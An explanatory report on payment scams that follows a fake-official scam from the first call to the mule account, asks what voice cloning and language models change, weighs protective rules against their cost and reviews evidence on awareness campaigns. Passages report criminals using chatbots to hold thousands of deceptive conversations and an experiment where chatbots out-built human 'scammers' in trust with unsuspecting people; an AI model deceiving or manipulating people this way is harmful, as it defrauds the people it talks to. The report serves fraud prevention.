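# Do simple rules of thumb still protect people from AI-driven scams?

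## How payment scams work and what AI changes in them

A payment scam is a fraud in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money, or into giving away the access or information needed to take it. This kind of deception, which requires no break-in to the person's device or account, is called social engineering. The criminal may pose as a bank, a police officer, a supplier, a lover or a grandchild.

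The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime in the United States, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Reported losses were $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. Fraud, as opposed to hacking or ransomware, accounted for about 85% of that money, and fake investments alone for $8.6 billion.

Banks, police forces and charities often respond with protective rules, which are short instructions that people can follow without analysing the case, such as "hang up and call back" or "never share a one-time code". Many of these rules date from a time when a convincing scam call needed a person to make it. Voice cloning and language models have changed that. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to produce speech that sounds like them. Language models are AI systems that can write and hold a conversation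 in ordinary language. How much these technologies weaken a rule depends on the stage of the scam at which the rule applies, and on who else could intervene at that stage.

### One scam, from the first call to the last account

The fake-official scam described in the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) goes through every stage. In the first half of 2026, victims lost S$90.8 million in 1,363 reported cases, about S$66,600 a case. Two in five victims were 65 or older.

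The scam begins with an unexpected call. In 94.2% of the cases the caller claims to work for a bank, a phone company or another financial firm. The phone company has the best chance of stopping the scam at this stage, and the victim's bank doesn't know about it yet. Singapore's carriers blocked more than 70 million potential scam calls and 11 million text messages in those six months, and over 1.3 million subscribers have switched on a feature that refuses every call from abroad. When the scammer uses WhatsApp, the other common channel, it is up to the platform to stop the scam. The victim can choose not to answer, but many people do answer calls from strangers. In the survey behind AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud*, 21% of US adults said they do so at least half the time.

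The caller then gives a cover story, such as a suspicious card transaction, a new phone line in the victim's name or an unpaid bill. When the victim denies all knowledge of it, the caller has a reason to pass them on to an "officer" of the central bank, the law ministry or the police, who accuses them of money laundering. The phone company can do little by this point because it has already let the call through, and hardly anyone else besides the victim can help. The victim can still make a call-back, which means ending the contact and ringing the institution on a number obtained independently of the caller.

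The accusation causes panic, and the fake officer offers a way out, which is to move the victim's savings to a "safety account" that the government has supposedly set up, so sending the money feels like a precaution. Other scams rely on trust, which takes much longer to build. In the cryptocurrency investment scams that the FBI describes, criminals show the victim fake profits, offer loans so that the victim can put in more, and invent taxes and fees when the victim tries to withdraw. By this stage in either kind of scam, a relative, colleague or bank clerk who hears about the plan has a better chance of protecting the money than the victim does.

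At the payment stage, the sending bank can see the amount, the new payee and the customer's past behaviour, and it can compare names, delay the payment or refuse it. Criminals know this, and the Singapore police report that fake officials continue to have victims deposit cash at machines, or hand cash, gold and luxury watches to a courier. The sending bank can't intervene once the customer has left with the cash. The FBI received only about 725 complaints about such couriers in 2025, but the losses came to $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint. When victims buy valuables to hand over, shop staff may be the last people who could question them, so the Singapore police have started to brief dealers in precious stones and metals.

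Finally, the scammers have to move the money out of reach. A transfer usually lands in the account of a money mule, a person or account through which criminals receive stolen money and pass it on. Only the receiving bank can see that account filling and emptying. Banks can find more of these accounts when the police share information. In a Singapore trial, the police gave selected banks the details of scam-linked accounts, and for each one the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. Speed also matters. Singapore police froze S$97.7 million of scam money in the first half of 2026, while victims reported losing S$410.6 million, and freezing money does not in itself return it to victims. Only about S$8 million of the frozen money was cryptocurrency, which is harder to trace and cannot be recalled.

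### Authorised and unauthorised payments

The fake-official scam is an authorised payment scam, called authorised push payment (APP) fraud in Britain, because the victim makes the payment. In an unauthorised fraud, the criminal makes the payment using a password, card number or one-time code taken from the victim. Many of Singapore's phishing cases work this way. For example, a fake courier company texts to say that it could not deliver a parcel and asks for a small fee, the victim types in card or bank details, and the criminal spends from the account or adds the card to a phone wallet. The victim discovers the fraud from the transactions.

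Whether a protection works depends on whether the payment is unauthorised or authorised by the customer. In July 2026 Singapore added passkeys to Singpass, its national digital identity. A passkey works only on the genuine site, so a fake site cannot steal it. This is a good defence against the parcel scam, but it does nothing for a customer who logs in correctly, on their own phone, to move money to a "safety account". Much of a bank's fraud monitoring has the same weakness, since it looks for signs that someone else is using the account. Similarly, the rule "never share a one-time code" guards against unauthorised payments, while "never move money to keep it safe" guards against authorised ones. Someone who has learned only the first rule is still vulnerable to scams that use authorised payments. Refund rights often depend on this distinction too.

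Singapore's police found that victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, up from 78.8% a year earlier. This is a share of cases, not of money, and it covers more than impersonation. The country's most common scam is the online purchase that never arrives, which made up 3,865 of 16,821 cases with an average loss of about S$2,160, and shoppers who pay in advance presumably count as having made the transfer. Even so, scams in Singapore increasingly rely on persuasion, while phishing losses fell from S$30.0 million to S$9.6 million over the same year.

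The line between authorised and unauthorised payments is not always clear. Some phishing victims approve the criminal's transaction in their own banking app because they believe they are paying a parcel fee. Some victims of fake officials hand over a bank card and its PIN, and the criminal then withdraws the money. Unauthorised losses can also be large. In 2025, the FBI received about 4,700 complaints about criminals who posed as a bank's support staff and took over the victim's account, with losses of $359.7 million.

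### Four things AI can change

AI can change four things about a scam: how convincing the deception is, how much each attempt costs, how many attempts are made, and how well the scammer can adapt to the victim's answers. It helps to consider these changes separately because a protection can still work against one and fail against another.

The quality of AI-generated fakes gets most of the attention. A language model can write a clean email in the style of a chief executive, and a scammer can follow it up by phone with a cloned voice. The FBI describes fake investment clubs that use generated videos of celebrities and business leaders. Hiya, a company that tracks unwanted calls, says scammers also use AI to remove foreign accents and to write scripts that suit the place where the victim lives. These improvements weaken recognition rules, which tell people to look for signs of a fake, such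 as bad spelling or a robotic voice. But quality matters less in some scams. The Singapore victim has never heard the supposed officer speak, so the criminal has no voice to copy.

AI also makes scam calls cheaper, and this may be the more important change. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* that the need for human operators used to limit phone scams. According to a calculation in *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the same work, automated calls already pay for themselves with several models. Once an attempt costs little, it becomes worth calling people whose savings would not have repaid an hour of a human caller's time.

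The number of scam attempts will not necessarily rise as fast as their cost falls. Criminals also need phone numbers, online accounts and websites, which the authorities keep taking away. Singapore's police disrupted some 47,500 mobile lines and 52,200 websites in six months. Above all, criminals need mule accounts. Attempts are also already frequent. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026), 58% of US adults said they receive messages, calls or advertisements every day that they suspect are scams.

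AI affects rules of thumb most directly by letting software adapt to what a person says. Human callers have been effective but expensive because they can answer questions, which a recorded message cannot. A language model can answer too, and in many conversations at once. The FBI reports that investment scammers already use AI to generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its reader. Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots spent a week chatting with 22 unsuspecting people and outperformed human "scammers" by some measures. The experiment was small and tested only trust-building, which is the opening part of such a scam.

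AI mainly affects the first three stages of a payment scam: contact, story, and trust or panic. The victim still has to pay, and the criminal has to receive the money. Checks on the payment should therefore stay effective longer than checks on the caller, although criminals can weaken payment checks too by coaching victims on how to answer a bank's questions.

### How much fraud involves AI

Nobody knows how much fraud involves AI, and the official counts need careful reading. The FBI recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025 (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). In business email compromise, one of the largest payment frauds, a scammer poses as an executive or supplier, usually by email, to divert a company's payment.

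| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0m | $8,648.6m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | $3,046.6m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5m | $2,134.7m | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0m | $929.3m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | $797.9m | 0.9% |

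The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence, which can count too many cases or too few. A complaint about a bogus "AI trading" product would qualify even if the criminals had used no AI themselves, and investment scams make up 71% of AI-related losses. Victims who never suspected AI was involved would not mention it, so their complaints would be missed. Of the $8.6 billion in reported investment losses, only $632 million is labelled AI-related, and the FBI takes this gap as proof that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The FBI may be right, but the gap would also appear if most of those scammers had not used AI, and the complaints are not enough to tell which explanation is true.

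British figures show the same trend, but they also depend on victims to identify AI. According to the City of London Police, reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024-25 to 956 in 2025-26, and losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Some of that rise is probably real, but some may come from victims who have read about cloned voices and now think to mention them.

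Most fraud also never reaches an official count. AARP found that only 14% of American victims had reported the crime to the FBI or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, and 25% to local police. In Gallup's survey *United States of Scams* (2026), 6% of adults said they were scammed in 2025. Gallup put their losses at $68 billion, more than four times the amount in the FTC's complaints. One likely reason for the under-reporting is that most losses are small. In 56% of cases the victim lost $500 or less, although the average loss was $5,578. The official dollar totals are therefore far too low, but this does not show whether AI's share of them is too low as well.

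The family-distress scam, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, gets more attention than its recorded losses would suggest. The FBI puts the 2025 losses at a little over $5 million, and its wording does not make clear whether every case involved a cloned voice. Under-reporting cannot explain why this figure is so far below the losses from AI-related investment scams. If only 14% of distress-scam losses were reported, the true total would be about $36 million, but the same reporting rate would raise investment losses by the same factor. For the two totals to match, the ratio of actual to reported losses would have to be more than a hundred times as high for distress scams as for investment scams.

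A better explanation is that the distress caller has a few hours and can get only what the family can send that day, while the investment scammer has months and keeps coming back. The average AI-related investment complaint involved about $145,000. Some relatives will also have reported a distress call as an ordinary emergency scam, without guessing that software produced the voice. Although the small total doesn't make a distress call less harmful to the family that gets it, an organisation with one budget for protection should not spend most of it on these calls.

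Unlike complaints, recordings of calls do not depend on the victim noticing anything. Hiya, which keeps more than 100,000 phone numbers as bait for unwanted callers, reported that one in four of the calls it reviewed in early 2025 contained AI-generated audio. However, Hiya has a commercial interest in the subject, and generated audio also has honest uses such as appointment reminders. A 2026 analysis of 10,211 real scam and spam calls found signs that people still staff many operations.

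Scam calls that keep office hours suggest employees working shifts, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. An earlier American study of automated calls, reviewed by the telecoms site Commsrisk, also found that volume peaked in working hours and dropped at the weekend. The FBI provides firmer evidence of organised operations. It attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams, the costliest kind of fraud it recorded in 2025 at $7.2 billion, to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour.

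## What each kind of protective rule depends on

A protective rule helps only as long as the scammer cannot get round it, whether the caller is a person or a program. Official campaigns in the United States, Britain, Singapore and Australia offer recognition rules, conduct rules, code words and pause rules, which tell people to wait or talk to someone before they pay.

### Four kinds of rule

Recognition rules depend on scammers making mistakes that genuine callers and writers do not make. A British government checklist, Stop! Think Fraud's *How to spot a phishing email*, still includes spelling and grammar mistakes, though it notes that phishing emails have become more sophisticated. The advice suited early phishing emails, which were full of errors, as the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley recalled in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). Criminals then switched to web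 addresses that differed from the real one by a single character, and the advice had to change. Language models write correct English, so people can no longer count on scammers making language mistakes. According to the National Cyber Security Centre's *How To Spot A Scam*, some scams now fool even experts. A factsheet by Deep Truth Project and Friends Against Scams, a partnership that includes Britain's National Trading Standards, tells people not to rely on spelling or on glitches in a video, and adds that careful listeners cannot reliably pick out a cloned voice.

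Some recognition rules concern behaviour instead. The FTC's *Four Signs That It's a Scam* lists pretending to be from a known organisation, bringing up a problem or a prize, pressing for immediate action and insisting on a particular way to pay. These signs last better, because a scammer with a perfect fake voice still has to ask for money. But a chatbot can talk to someone for weeks before applying any pressure, and by then the victim trusts it. Genuine calls can be urgent too, such as those from a hospital or a bank that has spotted fraud.

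Conduct rules depend on people following them, not on how convincing the fake is. "Never pay a caller in gift cards" works as well against a perfect imitation of a tax officer as against a bad one. The FTC also tells people never to move money to "protect" it and never to share a verification code. In Singapore, onePA's *Beware of Impersonation Scams* lists four things that officials never do over the phone. One is transferring the call to the police, a step that the fake-official scam there relies on.

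A conduct rule can be hard to keep to when a scammer is coaching the victim. The Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), written for the FTC, describes a study of people who had paid scammers with gift cards. The scammers had coached them to ignore the warning signs they saw in the shops. A conduct rule also covers only the action it names. A Wells Fargo customer who commented on the FTC's page reported losing $9,770 to a caller who never asked for a password or a code. The caller had the customer log in as usual and then talked them through the wire transfers.

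"Hang up and call back" is also a conduct rule, but it depends on the scammer being unable to supply the number or stay on the line. Deep Truth Project and Friends Against Scams warn that criminals can sometimes keep a line open after the victim thinks the call is over, and suggest using a different phone.

A code word works if the scammer does not know it and the relative remembers it. Stop! Think Fraud's *How to spot phone fraud* advises hanging up at once on a supposed relative who can't give the agreed phrase, and the Los Angeles County Department of Consumer and Business Affairs (2023) tells families to ask for the word before doing anything else. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* instead suggests asking a question that only the real person could answer, such as what kind of dog they have. This is weaker because, as the same page warns, scammers collect personal details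 from social media, and people post pictures of their dogs there.

A code word can also fail when someone other than the relative asks for the money. AARP's *AI Scams Are on the Rise. Detecting Them Is Next to Impossible* (2026) describes how Sharon Brightwell, a retired teacher in Florida, heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing on the phone about a car accident. A man posing as a police officer then took over and demanded $15,000 in cash, which she gave to a courier. Nobody would expect a police officer to know the family's word, so a family that uses one needs to require it from anyone who asks for money on a relative's behalf.

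Pause rules depend on the scam failing once the victim has time or someone to help. The scam against Brightwell failed when the callers came back for another $30,000 and her grandson used a locator app to see that his mother was at work. The factsheet from Deep Truth Project and Friends Against Scams proposes waiting at least an hour before answering any urgent request for money, on the grounds that real emergencies, unlike scams, survive a pause. That is true of the distress call, but an investment scammer who has spent months on a victim can wait another hour. The evidence for delay is also thin. The Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group cites a field test in which people who had learned about scammers' tactics and the value of delay were much less likely to respond to a fraudulent offer later, but the group could not tell whether the advice to delay had contributed.

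| Rule | Kind | What it depends on | Does AI remove that condition? | Cost in genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for spelling mistakes | Recognition | The scammer writes badly | Yes | Suspicion of honest people who write badly |
| Be wary of urgency and secrecy | Recognition | The scammer needs to hurry or isolate the victim | Partly, since software can afford to be patient | Real emergencies and bank alerts look suspicious |
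| Never click a link in a message | Conduct | The person can reach the sender another way | No | A search or a typed address, often daily |
| Never share a one-time code | Conduct | The scammer needs the code, and no genuine caller asks for it | No | None, unless a company asks for codes by phone |
| Never move money to keep it safe | Conduct | The person keeps to it | No | Practically none |
| Never pay a caller in gift cards | Conduct | The person keeps to it, and the scammer has no other payment route | No | Practically none |
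| Hang up and call back | Conduct | The scammer does not control the number or the line | No | A few minutes, or longer in a queue |
| Ask for the family code word | Code word | The scammer does not know it, and the relative remembers it | No, unless someone has posted or revealed it | An awkward moment, or a refusal to a relative who forgot |
| Give no urgent money request an answer within the hour | Pause | The scam cannot survive an hour | Partly, since waiting costs software little | An hour's delay in a real emergency |
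| Tell someone you trust before paying | Pause | The scammer cannot keep the victim isolated | Partly, since a chatbot can become the trusted person | A phone call and some privacy |

### What it costs to follow advice

The last column is where Herley began. People who ignore security advice seem lazy or ignorant, but he argued that many of them are making a sensible choice. Advice protects against a harm that strikes few people, and it costs everyone effort. It is worth following only if

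cost of following it < Δp × H,

where H is the harm to a victim and Δp is the amount by which the advice lowers the yearly chance of becoming one. Suppose that an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Averaged over everyone, the harm is a tenth of an hour a year, so advice that takes more than 0.98 seconds a day wastes more time than the attack does.

He then applied this to phishing, putting American losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents buys less than three minutes. Any advice that took longer than that per year would cost more than it could save, even if it stopped all phishing. If everyone spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage. Banks also refunded most of the stolen money, so customers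 often saved almost nothing by avoiding phishing.

The argument is weaker for authorised payment scams. The American rule that Herley relied on, Regulation E, limits a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers, but the FTC warns people not to assume that their bank or investment fund will protect them from this kind of scam. The losses are also larger. Consumers reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to FTC figures in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. That is about $13 for each of roughly 270 million American adults, or about an hour and three quarters a year at $7.25 an hour. Gallup's estimate of $68 billion for all scams gives about $250 each, or 35 hours. Both figures are upper limits on what advice could save, because no advice prevents every loss.

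With these figures, rules that people must apply to every message still do badly. Someone who inspects ten messages a day for five seconds each spends about five hours a year. The imposter losses in the FTC's count are too small to justify that much time, and on Gallup's figure the inspections would have to prevent about 15% of all scam losses to break even. A rule such as "never move money to keep it safe" takes a minute to learn and then no more time until someone asks for such a transfer. Herley's objection therefore applies strongly to recognition rules and hardly at all to most conduct rules.

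Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested whether people weigh costs against risks. They gave 150 online workers an account at a simulated bank, with up to $5 of real money in it, and told each participant that a staged hack had a 1%, 20% or 50% chance of emptying the account. Participants could switch on a second login step by text message, which cut that risk by half or by 90%. About half of the choices were the most profitable ones after counting the extra login time at the participant's wage, and people chose better when the risk was high. They also tended to stick with their first choice.

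So ignored advice is not necessarily worthless, since about half of the people who ignore it may be choosing badly. But Redmiles and colleagues largely agree with Herley's main point. They calculate that pushing everyone to adopt a measure can waste more than it saves, while persuading only people at high risk can bring a gain. Their participants knew the exact risk, could lose only a few dollars and had nobody frightening them on the phone, so the results apply better to account settings than to what people do during a scam.

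Evidence about real outcomes is scarce. *Systematic Analysis and Comparison of Security Advice as Datasets* (2022) mentions a study of laptop and desktop users that found no strong link between ignoring common advice and having a compromised machine. That supports Herley, but the study looked at break-ins to devices, and scammers who rely on persuasion don't need to break into a device.

### Too much advice

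Even rules that take little effort add up. Herley counted 51 tips for home users from the US government's computer emergency team, each with at least a page of explanation. A decade later, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, collected 1,264 online documents and found 374 different pieces of advice. They asked 1,586 members of the public and 41 security professionals to rate the advice. Most of it was understandable and seemed feasible, but choosing what to follow was difficult. The professionals considered 89% of the pieces effective and placed 118 of them among the "top 5" things a user should do. The public put 146 in its top three, and its priorities had little or no relation to the professionals'.

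The figure of 118 probably overstates the disagreement. Three professionals rated each piece of advice, and each professional rated only about 27 pieces, so nobody had to rank the whole list. The ratings also measure what experts believe, not whether the advice prevents harm. Still, the finding that nobody knows what to drop fits how people write advice. For *Who Comes Up with this Stuff?*, Neil, Sri Ramulu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who write security advice and found that these writers try to cover as much as possible, revise mainly after major incidents and seldom cut anything.

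Scam advice has the same problem. AARP follows its article on AI scams with nine things to do, but six of them, such as changing passwords, freezing credit and deleting unused apps, guard mainly against identity theft or break-ins and would not have helped Brightwell. The advice also conflicts. One British campaign still tells people to look for spelling mistakes, while another's factsheet says scams no longer contain them.

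Australia has adopted a single message for all agencies and businesses, described in Scamwatch's *Implementing Stop. Check. Protect*, after consumer research found that the volume of conflicting advice overwhelmed people. *Echoes in the Digital Abyss* (2026) also recommends short guidance with little jargon, as people may accept advice more readily if it takes little effort to follow. But a short slogan can still contain a rule that is hard to follow. In the version on the Tax Practitioners Board's *Be scam aware* page, "Check" includes never clicking a link in a message. Anyone who tracks parcels or books appointments by text will probably break that rule within days, usually without harm, and may then take the other rules less seriously.

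### False alarms and the institutions that cause them

The value of a warning sign depends on how often honest people show it. Accounts staff who have learned to spot suspicious callers would be doing well if they caught 90% of frauds and wrongly suspected 5% of genuine callers. If one call in 500 is fraudulent, then out of 10,000 calls they would catch 18 of the 20 frauds but also suspect 499 of the 9,980 genuine callers. Only 18 of the 517 alarms would be right, about one in 29. For half the alarms to be right, staff could wrongly suspect no more than about one genuine caller in 550.

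How often an alarm is right depends heavily on the share of calls that are fraudulent. If one call in ten is fraudulent, as may be true of calls from strangers to a private phone, two out of three alarms raised by the same staff would be correct. Where fraud is rare, people learn from experience that alarms are usually wrong. Herley found this with browser warnings about website certificates. Practically all of them came from badly configured honest sites, and users had learned to click past them.

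A conduct rule avoids the problem as long as no honest caller makes the forbidden request. If all 20 fraudulent callers ask for a one-time code and no genuine caller does, every request for a code is fraudulent. But if one in 500 of the roughly 10,000 genuine callers also asks for one, about 20 requests are honest, and the rule is wrong about half the time. Institutions can therefore make a good rule unreliable even if they rarely break it.

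Documented exceptions are easy to find:

- Herley noted that Bank of Ireland ran its online banking at an address called 365online, which did not contain the bank's name, while customers were learning to check addresses for exactly that.
- onePA tells Singaporeans to make sure that a government text comes from the sender "gov.sg", and then makes exceptions for National Service call-ups and emergency services. Both are messages that a frightened person would obey.
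- In January and February 2026, police and five Singapore banks sent more than 2,200 unannounced texts to customers whom they suspected of being scam victims. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 300 Ongoing Scams* (2026), the texts averted about S$24 million in losses.

The Singapore alerts were clearly worth sending, but they accustom customers to urgent texts about their money, which scammers also send. An institution can limit the damage by leaving links and phone numbers out of its alerts and asking customers to call the number on their card, so that a copied alert doesn't connect them to the scammer.

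A rule's reliability also depends on its wording. ScamShield's *I can ACT against scams Campaign* promises Singaporeans only that agencies and banks will never send links that ask for personal information or banking details. That is easier for institutions than avoiding links altogether. The FTC says both that people should never share a code and that no caller will ever ask for one. A company that texts a code to a customer who has rung its helpline, and asks them to read it out, breaks the first rule but not the second. "Never give a code to someone who rang you" would also hold in that case.

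### Why losses can stay the same when a rule works

A rule can make scams less likely to succeed and still leave total losses unchanged if scammers make more attempts. Total losses are the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the average loss per successful scam. If a rule cuts the success rate by a share r, losses return to their old level once the number of attempts has grown by a factor of 1/(1−r).

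| Cut in success per attempt (r) | Growth in attempts that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

A rule usually stops a smaller share of scams, r, than it seems to, because not everyone follows it. If a conduct rule would stop half of all scams when followed, and 60% of people keep to it under pressure, r is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. About 43% more attempts would then bring the number of successful scams back to its original level.

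The calculation assumes that the extra attempts reach people who are as easy to deceive as the earlier targets, that the average loss stays the same and that scammers do not find a way round the rule. Extra calls to people who have already refused would succeed less often, so the real growth needed may be higher. If scammers adapt, r falls and less growth is needed. The number of attempts also cannot grow freely while criminals are short of mule accounts. Even when growth in attempts cancels the reduction in losses from a measure, the measure is still worth having, because losses would otherwise have risen by the full growth in attempts. A family that keeps to its rules is also better off than one that doesn't, whatever happens to total national losses.

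Cheaper calls also make rules less of a deterrent. If a call costs a scammer $1 and brings in $1.50 on average, a rule that halves the success rate cuts the income to 75 cents and makes the calls unprofitable. If software lowers the cost to 10 cents, the same rule leaves a profit of 65 cents a call, so the calls continue.

### Which rules to choose

A household should start with rules against requests that no honest institution makes: moving money to keep it safe, paying a caller in gift cards, and handing cash or gold to a courier. The US government site Military Consumer phrases such rules as sentences to listen for, such as "Buy gold bars and hand them to someone", which makes it easier to notice when a rule applies. For calls about relatives, the household can use a code word and a call-back. A pause is worthwhile before any payment that the household could not afford to lose, and telling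 someone is better than only waiting, because another person has not spent the last hour listening to the scammer. The household no longer needs to check for spelling mistakes and glitches.

A bank or employer should first check its own calls and messages against the rules it teaches, then either stop those that break the rules or reword the rules. It should reserve the measures that take more work for people at higher risk, such as staff who can release payments.

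A rule is failing if people can recite it but add an exception, such as "unless it's the bank", or if a relative cannot produce the code word on an ordinary day. For an institution, it is a bad sign if many customers ask whether its genuine messages are scams. Another bad sign is displacement, in which scammers move to victims, channels or payment routes that a measure does not cover. For instance, gift-card losses fall while losses through couriers rise. If a smaller share of attempts succeeds but total losses hold steady, scammers are probably making more attempts, and teaching the rule more widely may not keep up.

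## Whether public awareness campaigns reduce losses

A rule protects people only if they know it, remember it and act on it while a scammer is talking to them. Governments and banks usually rely on awareness campaigns for this, and they tend to judge a campaign by how many people saw it. One month-long campaign in Australia and New Zealand distributed 2,600 posters and 282,000 flyers. A 2008 evaluation found that people became more aware of fraud and reported it more often, but it offered little evidence on whether fraud had fallen, according to Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*

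The best evidence comes from recorded fraud cases, money lost and payments people sent to criminals. Researchers in Denmark, Uganda and the United States have collected such evidence. Other studies have used mock scams or questionnaires, which can show that people learned something but not that they would avoid losing money to a real scam.

### One message to every customer

In late September 2020 Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 5% of the market, warned customers over 40 through its online banking portal that criminals were phoning customers and posing as the tax office, the police or other authorities. It combined a conduct rule with a call-back by telling customers to hang up at once and phone the bank if a caller asked for their social security number or the code to NemID, the Danish login for banking and government services.

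Jensen and colleagues studied all 247 customers who had a recorded fraud case of more than 1,000 kroner (about $150) in the six months before or after the message, along with a random sample of 1,200 other customers. The message suited the problem, since 149 of the 247 cases were phone phishing. The researchers first compared the change in fraud between customers who did and did not receive the message, to keep a general rise in fraud from distorting the result. They then looked for a drop in fraud at age 40, the bank's cutoff for receiving the message. Neither method showed a significant effect, and the average loss per case did not change either.

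The message may still have reduced fraud, because the study would probably have missed a real fall of 10% or 20%. The first comparison divides the 247 cases into four groups (warned and unwarned customers, before and after the message). Even if the groups were equal, with about 62 cases each, chance alone could produce an apparent fall of almost 40%. However, the raw numbers show no sign of improvement, because after the message the share of fraud victims rose more among customers over 40 than among younger ones.

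The bank also did not know who had opened the message. One of its own anti-fraud experts noted that campaigns like this tell people not to trust callers who claim to be from a bank or the police, even though banks and the police send the campaigns. A customer who trusts the bank enough to follow its message may also trust a caller who claims to be from the bank. The Danish result is therefore evidence against one cheap way of teaching the rule, but much weaker evidence about the rule itself.

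Britain has spent far more on its national campaign, Stop! Think Fraud. The first paid advertising ran in February and March 2024, according to Modern Civil Service's *Stop! Think Fraud* (2024), a government blog. According to the evaluation results in BioCatch's *A good start with a missed landing*, the campaign reached 96% of people, and 65% remembered it when prompted. In experiments, exposure to the campaign cut scam victimisation by 27% immediately and 8% six weeks later. These figures do not come from fraud records. BioCatch also sells fraud detection to banks, so it benefits from concluding that advice is not enough.

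If the figures are right, a campaign has to be repeated often to keep working. A fall from 27% to 8% in six weeks means the effect halves about every three and a half weeks, assuming it fades at a steady rate. One burst of advertising a year would then reduce victimisation by only about 2.5% on average. A burst every six weeks would reduce it by about 16%, if each one restored the full effect.

### Letters to people who have already paid

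Mass campaigns treat everyone alike, but losses are very unequal. The US Postal Inspection Service, the federal police force for the mail, seized the customer databases of four businesses that ran fake sweepstakes, lotteries and psychic services. *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023) analysed these records, which cover almost 1.4 million American victims over nearly 20 years. The 9% of victims who paid more than 20 times accounted for 62% of the $347 million in losses, while the roughly 38% who paid only once accounted for 3%.

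The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 2,253 households whose payments to scammers the inspectors had intercepted in the post. Every household got its payment envelope back, and the control group received nothing else. A second group received a letter explaining that the payment had gone to an address under investigation for fraud and giving tips on recognising scam mail. A third group received the same letter, a brochure inviting them to become a "Fraud Fighter", and four further mailings over several weeks, such as a newsletter with other victims' stories and a crossword. The researchers avoided the word "victim" because earlier research suggested that it threatens people's self-image and can make a warning backfire. For four months, the inspectors recorded which households posted money to a scammer again.

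| Group | Households | Paid a scammer again | Share | Cut compared with no letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | 766 | 219 | 28.6% | |
| One letter | 763 | 200 | 26.2% | about 8% |
| Several mailings | 724 | 170 | 23.5% | about 18% |

A conference abstract by DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization*, reports larger reductions of 8.6% and 22.4%. The first roughly matches the household counts, but the second is too high. The journal article, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026), *Calling all fraud fighters!*, reports that the campaign reduced revictimization by five percentage points, which fits the counts. That result is statistically significant (p = 0.029), but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from one point to nearly ten. The difference after a single letter is small enough to be due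 to chance.

A five-point drop means that one household in 20 stopped paying, so the inspectors would have to send about 100 mailings to stop one household from paying within four months. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the household would have lost. The average payment was only $24 for a sweepstakes scam and $34 for a psychic scam, but people who paid more than 20 times lost $1,771 on average. The trial did not record how much households paid.

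The trial also provides little evidence of how long the effect lasts. The researchers had planned to monitor the households for six months to a year, but the contractor who intercepted scam mail at New York's JFK Airport left and the inspectors could not fill the post. The last mailings went out in early May 2023 and the monitoring ended in July. The third group was still receiving mailings for part of the monitoring period, which may have increased the effect.

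Most of the benefit came from long-term repeat victims. Among them, 31.6% of the control group paid again, compared with 25.6% of those sent several mailings. The researchers had expected the mailings to work best on new victims, but only 7% of those paid again, so there was less to prevent. In a later summary, *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (2025), Langton and DeLiema add that nobody has tested the approach on people who have never paid a scammer, or on scams that arrive by phone, text or social media.

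### Whether a warning about one scam protects against another

Jensen and colleagues also summarise two experiments that tested phone warnings on past victims. In the earlier one, published by the AARP Foundation in 2003, volunteers reached 119 people listed on call sheets the FBI had seized from fraudsters. Some heard a warning about telemarketing fraud, and others answered questions about television. Within five days, a caller tried a fraudulent sales pitch on them, and those who had heard the warning were significantly less likely to fall for it.

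Scheibe and colleagues (2014) used a similar method to test whether protection carries over from one scam to another. Volunteers called 895 past victims and either warned them about the scam that the researchers would later imitate, warned them about a different scam, or asked them about television. Two or four weeks later, a caller tried the mock scam on them. Both warnings made people less susceptible. People warned about the same scam more often refused outright, while those warned about a different one tended only to be sceptical. But the warning about the same scam seemed to weaken with time, and the warning about a different scam did not.

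So protection does carry over from one scam to another, at least for a month and among people whom scammers have already cheated. Perhaps a specific warning works only while people remember its details, whereas any recent warning makes them warier of strangers who call with offers. A bank that sees a wave of one scam could therefore warn customers about that scam, but should expect the warning to weaken within weeks. AI-generated scripts make this worse, because criminals can easily change the story once the warnings have spread.

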